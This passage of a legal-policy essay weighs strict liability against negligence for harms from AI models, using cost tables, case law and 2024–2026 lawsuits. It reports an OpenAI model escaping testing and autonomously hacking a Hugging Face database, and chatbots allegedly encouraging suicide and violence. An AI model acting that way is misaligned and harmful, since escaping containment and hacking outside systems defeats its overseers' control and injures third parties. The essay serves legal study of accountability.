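The constitutional limits look harder to overcome. Weil's proposed punitive award is 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out a punitive award of 145 times the compensation and wrote that few awards well beyond a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process. Nine times $10 million is $90 million, less than a twentieth of what Weil wants. The limit is not absolute. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Court upheld a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), it ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, and nearly everyone threatened by a trillion-dollar catastrophe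 would be outside the case. A state legislature could abolish the recklessness requirement, and Weil thinks a statute might also ease the due-process problem by giving developers fair warning, but fair warning would not resolve the objection to punishing developers for harm to people outside the case.

Even with more favorable law, the proposal works only if dangerous systems tend to cause small accidents first, as Weil concedes. A few accidents would be enough, and in principle none need happen as long as developers expect them. But a developer that is confident its model will either behave well or cause a catastrophe has little reason to fear near-miss damages. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents without making a catastrophe any less likely. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem. The escape of an OpenAI model from testing in July 2026 is some evidence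 for his view, because it exposed a serious failure without causing a catastrophe, but a more capable model might cause one without any such warning.

### When the developer cannot pay

Ramakrishnan accepts that the worst accidents could bankrupt even the richest developers, but he thinks this counts against strict liability, under which a company loses everything after a catastrophe however careful it was. Under negligence, it can keep its assets if it persuades a jury that it took reasonable care, which gives its lawyers an argument for better precautions.

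Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a 2% risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three safety regimes. He gives the costs and risks. The last three columns of the table are calculated here from his figures, assuming that the developer cares only about money and can lose at most $5 billion.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected loss | Developer's total | Society's total |
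|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the developer picks the basic regime, although the comprehensive one is by far the best for society.

Negligence can do better than strict liability if courts treat the advanced regime as reasonable care. A developer that adopts the advanced regime then spends $50 million and owes nothing after a catastrophe, so it prefers that to the basic regime, which costs it $60 million. But if courts insist on the comprehensive regime, the developer sticks with the basic regime, because complying would mean spending $200 million on safety.

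This is awkward for Ramakrishnan, because Hand's formula requires the comprehensive regime. Moving up to it from the advanced regime costs $150 million and prevents $800 million of expected harm. In this example, the developer takes more care when the court demands less than it should. An unpredictable jury could have the same effect. Suppose the developer expects a jury to find the basic regime negligent every time and the advanced regime negligent 30% of the time. The advanced regime then costs it $57.5 million on average, slightly less than the basic one. Ramakrishnan does say that the incentive depends on how closely courts' judgments track the reductions in risk.

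So negligence eases the problem, but his example still supports what he and his co-authors wrote in 2024 about very large harms. A regulator could require the comprehensive regime and punish violations before any catastrophe, while the company can still pay. Weil's punitive damages could also work in principle, because the basic regime creates $2 billion of expected harm, which the developer could afford to pay after a near miss.

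A developer with assets above $30 billion would choose the comprehensive regime if courts required it, and one with assets above $37.5 billion would also choose it under strict liability. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is much richer than that. But a larger catastrophe would justify more expensive precautions, and the same problem would then recur at higher asset levels.

A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would make rival AI firms jointly cover damages that one firm cannot afford, with riskier firms paying larger shares. More victims would get compensation, and firms would have a reason to watch one another. However, the firm that caused the catastrophe would still lose no more than it owns. Riskiness would also be estimated from factors such as computing power and revenue, which measure a firm's size better than its carefulness.

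### External benefits and subsidies

Weil claimed that strict liability would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. This is right only if the developer collects the benefits. Suppose a model would earn its developer $100 million, give $300 million of benefits to people who do not pay for it, and cause $150 million of expected harm to others. Society would gain $250 million, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $50 million, so it would not release the model.

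Weil proposes subsidising the benefits through grants, tax credits or prizes, while still making developers pay for the harm. A $60 million subsidy would make the model in this example viable. He adds that strict liability is easier for courts to apply because they don't have to decide what reasonable care involves.

Ramakrishnan replies that a subsidy to the company does not change how it designs the model. Suppose users ask a chatbot what dose of a common medicine is safe, and a few use the answer to harm themselves. If the developer must pay whenever that happens, it saves money by making the model refuse, even if the answers help far more people than they hurt. It receives the subsidy whether or not the model answers. Only a subsidy for giving that kind of answer in those circumstances would help, and a legislature is unlikely to write one for every use of a general-purpose model. Under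 negligence, the developer pays only if giving the answers was unjustified.

For ordinary uses, Ramakrishnan has the better argument. He gives the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to steal cryptocurrency. Hardly anyone would want the developer to pay for that theft just because its model taught well.

The argument is weaker for the capabilities that worry Weil most, since very few users need a model that can design new pathogens. Lawmakers could therefore limit strict liability to harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw the line. He asks whether the ability to find weaknesses in sophisticated code, or in simple code, would count as abnormally dangerous if the ability to attack critical infrastructure without human help does. He thinks a court could answer only by making the same judgments about risk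 and justification that negligence law already requires. He also notes that releasing a model with strong hacking abilities might sometimes help defenders more than attackers.

But a rough line may be good enough. Judges, not juries, decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, and a legislature could settle the matter by statute. Drawing the line once could cost less than having a new jury assess reasonable care in every case.

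Under negligence, even a careful developer might withhold useful capabilities to avoid being sued, because juries make mistakes and trials are expensive. Ramakrishnan suggests that judges may need to dismiss many negligence claims early, but some victims of real carelessness would then get nothing.

### Whether releasing a model can be negligent

When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a smaller car would have been enough. Weil told AXRP that courts would treat AI developers similarly, examining how carefully a company built its model but not whether it should have built that kind of model. Economists call this the difference between the level of care and the level of activity.

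Weil takes the point further in *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes. He argues that there is some harmful behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent". In such cases the developer has not failed to take any reasonable precaution, so "negligence doctrine has no purchase". Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway, which gives it a reason to ask whether it should release the model at all.

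Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong about the law. Releasing a model despite a large remaining risk can itself be the careless act, and courts have reasoned this way about other activities. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's supreme court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball outside the ground, Lord Reid wrote that nobody should play cricket on a ground where the game creates a substantial risk. (The cricket club won, because the risk was small.)

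Ramakrishnan adds that people accept the ordinary risks of driving but have not similarly accepted the release of potentially dangerous AI systems. He found no case in which a developer argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Developers have instead claimed that they took reasonable precautions. This is weak evidence, since there have been few such cases and most defendants would rather tell a jury that they were careful.

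He is right that a release can be negligent, but *Lance* requires that the product be too harmful for anyone to use, which will rarely be true of a model that millions of people use for ordinary work. The third *Restatement* also allows judges to find no duty when a plaintiff claims that merely making a product was negligent. Weil's point seems strongest for less drastic choices. A jury might well find a company negligent for releasing a model that it expected to attack people. A court seems less likely to rule that the company should have waited another six months, or built a specialised scientific model instead of a general chatbot. Strict liability would make the company pay for harm resulting from those choices without any court having to rule on them.

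### Proving that carelessness caused the harm

Weil thinks many plaintiffs will struggle to prove that the developer's carelessness, and not just its model, caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, the plaintiff has to show that the test would have led the developer to fix the model or hold it back. This may be hard when nobody can trace the harmful behaviour through the model's inner workings. Strict liability would remove this step, although the plaintiff would still have to prove that the model caused the injury.

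Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole category of deserving plaintiffs, and Calabresi's reasoning in *Zuchowicz* is only one example. If a manufacturer fails to warn of a danger, the victim can rarely prove that she would have obeyed a warning, so some courts presume that she would have. A court of appeals went further in *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962). A sailor fell overboard, and nobody noticed he was missing until more than five hours after he was last seen. The captain did not attempt a rescue. Nobody could show that an attempt would have saved the sailor, but the court still held the defendant liable for full damages.

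These cases weaken Weil's objection but do not remove it. The leniency is largely up to the judge, and a plaintiff can count on it only after producing good evidence of carelessness.

Ramakrishnan suspects that strict liability could backfire when it is unclear whether the model made a difference, as with a cyberattack that might have happened anyway. Strong evidence of carelessness often persuades a judge to let a doubtful case reach the jury. If carelessness no longer mattered officially, judges might still take it into account without saying so, or they might dismiss more cases for lack of proof. He admits that the second possibility is speculative. It also matters less if plaintiffs can sue under both strict liability and negligence. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, has drafted a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly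 liable but leave negligence claims in place, so a plaintiff with strong evidence of carelessness could still use that evidence.

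## The first lawsuits and Ramakrishnan's 2026 revision

When the Lawfare article appeared, courts had decided almost nothing about companies that develop general-purpose AI models. The first suits mostly concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged people to kill themselves or others. None of the article's three hypothetical cases resembles these suits, but the suits depend on the same elements of negligence.

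### Garcia and Raine

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to the company's role-playing chatbots. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders. The defendants asked a federal judge to dismiss the case. When deciding such a request, a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim.

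In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead, including the negligence claim. She accepted that releasing the app could have created a foreseeable risk of harm, which was enough for a duty of care. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. At that early stage of the case, she also declined to hold that the chatbots' output was speech under the First Amendment.

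Ramakrishnan takes the ruling as some evidence that victims of egregious chatbot behaviour will find enough proof of carelessness to reach a jury. This evidence is thin, because the judge was assessing Garcia's allegations and not her proof. In January 2026 Bloomberg Law reported that Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle the case and four related ones, so a jury will probably never hear that proof.

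*Raine v. OpenAI* involves one of the developers that the 2024 article named. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued in San Francisco in August 2025 for wrongful death, strict products liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI had technology to detect and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not to stop Raine's conversations about self-harm. If that is true, breach should be fairly easy to argue, because OpenAI only needed to extend a safeguard it already had.

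The family also alleges that OpenAI moved the launch of its GPT-4o model to 13 May 2024 to beat a Google launch by one day. They say this cut months of planned safety testing to a week, and that chief executive Sam Altman overruled staff who wanted more time.

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly, including for effects on users' mental health, and that the model had passed. This is an argument that OpenAI took reasonable care, and a jury would have to decide whether the tests were good enough. OpenAI also alleges that Raine was already mentally ill, which bears on causation. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal post, predicts that the negligence claims in such cases will probably depend on causation.

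Raine is now part of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a coordinated proceeding in San Francisco. According to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026), the proceeding began in February with 12 suits, which the court paused until the proceeding had a trial judge. By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Swift (2026) wrote in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years.

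When KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) appeared on 1 December, the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI was negligent, and no jury seems to have returned a verdict.

### Victims who never used the chatbot

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung said in 2024 that developers owe a duty of care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk, and several lawsuits now test this. In August 2025, a man in Connecticut killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her (Fortune, 2025). The son's estate has sued separately in federal court. In April 2026 a judge ruled that the parallel state cases were not a reason to dismiss or pause that suit, according to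 Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He did not rule on whether OpenAI had been careless.

Two sets of suits concern shootings. Families of victims of a February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, accuse OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a defective product. They say OpenAI failed to report the shooter to the authorities after flagging her account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to Michigan Public (2026). The widow of a man killed in the 2025 attack at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss her case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

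The flag should make foreseeability easier to prove in the Canadian cases. But American courts do not usually require anyone to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), in which California's supreme court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect a person their patient threatens. The product claims partly avoid the general rule, because they concern what OpenAI supplied as well as what it failed to report.

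The widow has also had to argue that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The 2024 article did not consider a free-speech defence, which could matter a great deal for chatbots but would seem out of place in a case about an escaped worm.

Courts can occasionally act before the worst harm happens. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a California judge ordered the company to keep his account locked until a further hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. She could get the order only because she knew who threatened her and which model he used.

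### A real escape from testing

In July 2026, an OpenAI model escaped and hacked a database belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The escape resembles the 2024 worm hypothetical. Other AI models also broke into outside systems that year.

The researchers in the hypothetical case asked their model for a worm. The real case was more alarming in this respect, since Ramakrishnan describes the OpenAI model as "rogue" and its hacking operation as autonomous. But the OpenAI model attacked one company's database, while the hypothetical worm damaged millions of computers.

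Some lawsuits have followed, though not the kind that the 2024 article discussed. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for making unfounded claims about safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that the suits cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face incident. Iowa added a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents.

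Hugging Face itself does not appear to have sued. It might not have a good negligence claim even if OpenAI's containment was careless, because the cost of investigating an intrusion may count as a purely financial loss.

### A wider duty of care

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability but finds two gaps in it. He calls one the "remedial black-hole problem". When a human salesperson defrauds a customer, the customer can sue the salesperson and usually the employer. An AI sales agent is not a legal person, so it cannot commit fraud in the legal sense. The customer can sue the developer for negligence, but the economic-loss rule will usually defeat the claim. A similar limit on claims for emotional harm applies if a chatbot talks to a child in a highly sexualised way and causes severe distress.

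Ramakrishnan wants judges to extend the duty of care. A developer would have to take reasonable care not to release an AI agent that does things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Judges could also draw on other law, such as contract law. Instead, or in addition, they could recognise a duty not to cause financial or emotional harm by releasing a model that violates people's clear expectations of safety.

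Under either version, the defrauded customer would still have to prove that the developer was careless. Vicarious liability, by contrast, would make a developer liable for its model's "torts" much as an employer is liable for an employee's. Ramakrishnan thinks that approach has serious conceptual problems. Products liability might help the customer, but not people harmed by a model that its developer uses only internally.

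The proposal has its own problem, because fraud normally requires a lie. Suppose the sales agent falsely says that a used car has never been in an accident. A court can ask what a human salesperson knew and intended, but it is much less clear how to tell an AI model's lie from its mistake. The version based on safety expectations avoids this question, because customers do not expect to be misled either way. However, it would also cover many more cases, and courts limit claims for financial loss partly because one error can cost many people money.

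### Inferring carelessness from a malfunction

The other gap is in proving breach. Suppose a chatbot encourages a child to commit suicide. The family will probably find evidence of carelessness eventually, but Ramakrishnan worries about the cost and uncertainty of looking for it, which reduce the value of a settlement and may stop the family from suing at all.

Ramakrishnan's solution, the "behavioral malfunction doctrine", resembles *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v. Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a man in the street. The man could not show what the warehouse's workers had done wrong, but the court allowed an inference of negligence because barrels do not normally fall out of windows when people are careful. Under Ramakrishnan's doctrine, a jury could likewise infer negligence from a model's clearly flawed behaviour.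 In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

Courts could define a malfunction as behaviour that would be a crime or intentional tort if a person did it, that violates society's clear safety expectations, or that goes against the developer's specific intentions for the model. They could also leave the term undefined at first, as American courts once did with product "defects".

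The defrauded customer would need both of Ramakrishnan's changes, one to establish a duty and the other to make breach easier to prove. The family in the suicide case would need only the malfunction rule, because the ordinary duty of care already covers death. They would still have to prove that the chatbot's encouragement caused the death. Ramakrishnan suggests that courts might set a high bar for claims where a chatbot merely supplied information, though a developer should not be immune if it failed to install readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of distress.

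Ramakrishnan argues that such a malfunction means the developer either missed a serious risk that some precaution would have revealed, or knew about it and released the model anyway. But a model with hundreds of millions of users may occasionally behave terribly even if its developer was careful.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all chatbots come from careless developers, and that each of these encourages suicide in ten conversations a year, while each carefully developed chatbot does so in one. The careless developers' chatbots would then account for 10 of every 11 such conversations, or about 91%. If the careful developers' chatbots did it eight times a year, the share would be 10 in 18, or 56%, barely above the "more likely than not" standard in civil cases. Nobody knows the real rates, whereas judges in 1863 had a much better idea of how often barrels fall from well-run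 warehouses. This uncertainty is a good reason to prefer the milder version of the rule, which lets a jury reject the inference after hearing about the developer's tests.

Another objection is that plaintiffs who don't need to prove carelessness will do less to expose it. Lawsuits can bring out internal documents, damage a company's reputation and prompt regulators to act. Ramakrishnan replies that it is unfair to make a deserving plaintiff bear extra costs for the public's benefit. He adds that plaintiffs will still look for evidence of bad conduct because it can increase their damages, citing the allegations of rushed testing in Raine and similar suits. Those suits are weak support, since the plaintiffs sued under the existing rules and need such evidence for their negligence claims anyway.

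### The incentive not to look

Van der Merwe and colleagues warned in 2024 that negligence law might lead companies to minimise their liability instead of the risk. A developer might avoid investigating or documenting a danger, because a plaintiff could later use the record to show that the developer knew about it. They suggested that legislatures could require companies to investigate and document risks, could treat that work as evidence of reasonable care, or could replace negligence with strict liability for certain risks.

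By 2026 Ramakrishnan had concluded that no change to liability rules could adequately solve the problem. Careful records can help a developer's defence, but they can also help a plaintiff prove causation or win punitive damages. Makers of cars and toxic chemicals face similar incentives, but regulators can demand tests or information from them.

Strict liability might not help, even though a plaintiff would no longer need to show what the developer knew. That knowledge could still increase punitive damages and awards for pain and suffering. Evidence that a model causes harm would also become a greater legal risk to the developer, because that evidence alone could make it liable.

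Ramakrishnan's example is open release, in which a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to run. A developer that instead provides access through its own servers can keep records of how people use the model, and victims of a cyberattack can use those records to show that the attacker used it. If the weights are published, victims may have no evidence of this.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose misuse of a model would cause $100 million of damage. The chance of misuse is 1% if the developer keeps the model on its servers and 3% if it publishes the weights. Victims could prove the model's connection to the damage 80% of the time with server records but only 10% of the time without them. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $800,000 if it keeps the model on its servers and $300,000 if it publishes the weights, so the more dangerous release is cheaper for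 the developer.

A negligence rule can reverse this incentive. If a jury would consider the server release careful and the open release careless, the developer expects to pay nothing for the first and $300,000 for the second. But if the developer thinks a jury would find even the server release negligent half the time, its expected cost is $400,000, and publishing the weights is once again cheaper. Ramakrishnan accepts that the bad incentive exists under both rules and argues only that negligence also creates an incentive that can offset it.

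The recent suits make his worry look reasonable. OpenAI's flag on the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account is now evidence against the company, as are its admissions about the Hugging Face incident. A company that monitored and disclosed less would have given plaintiffs less evidence, although a jury might also consider poor monitoring careless.

The threat of liability has not stopped all disclosure. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and in June 2026 that one model had reached that point. But the public cannot tell how many tests AI companies decided not to run.

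A legislature could bar the use of developers' safety investigations as evidence in court, as many states do with hospitals' internal reviews of medical errors. Developers would then have less reason to avoid investigating, but victims would lose some of the best evidence of carelessness.

### From tort law first to urgent regulation

Ramakrishnan's emphasis has shifted more than once. The joint article of May 2024 ranked regulation above liability. That September, while California's governor was considering SB 1047, Ramakrishnan argued in the Wall Street Journal for building on tort law first, under the headline "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". According to chandsooran's blog summary in *Big Tobacco*, he argued that AI companies were already subject to tort law, and that the bill would clarify what reasonable care meant and force companies to be transparent before anything went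 seriously wrong. The headline seems to reverse the joint article's ranking, although the bill was itself partly regulation because it demanded transparency in advance.

In 2025 Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball wrote *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, which proposed regulating the large companies that develop frontier models rather than regulating individual models or uses. These rules would also apply before harm occurs.

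In 2026 Ramakrishnan called such regulation urgent, though he still wants negligence law as a backstop. Society depends heavily on AI developers to discover the dangers of their own models, and liability gives them a reason not to look. In a summary for the American Law Institute's blog, Ramakrishnan (2026) called tort liability "actively perverse" in certain important respects. In the joint article, he and his coauthors had hoped that legislatures could address this problem partly by rewriting liability rules. He now wants government institutions or neutral outside experts to investigate and evaluate the risks. These evaluators could require a test that a developer would rather not run, and they could see the results before anyone is hurt. Plaintiffs might still obtain those results later, so developers would still have some reason to be careful about what they write down.
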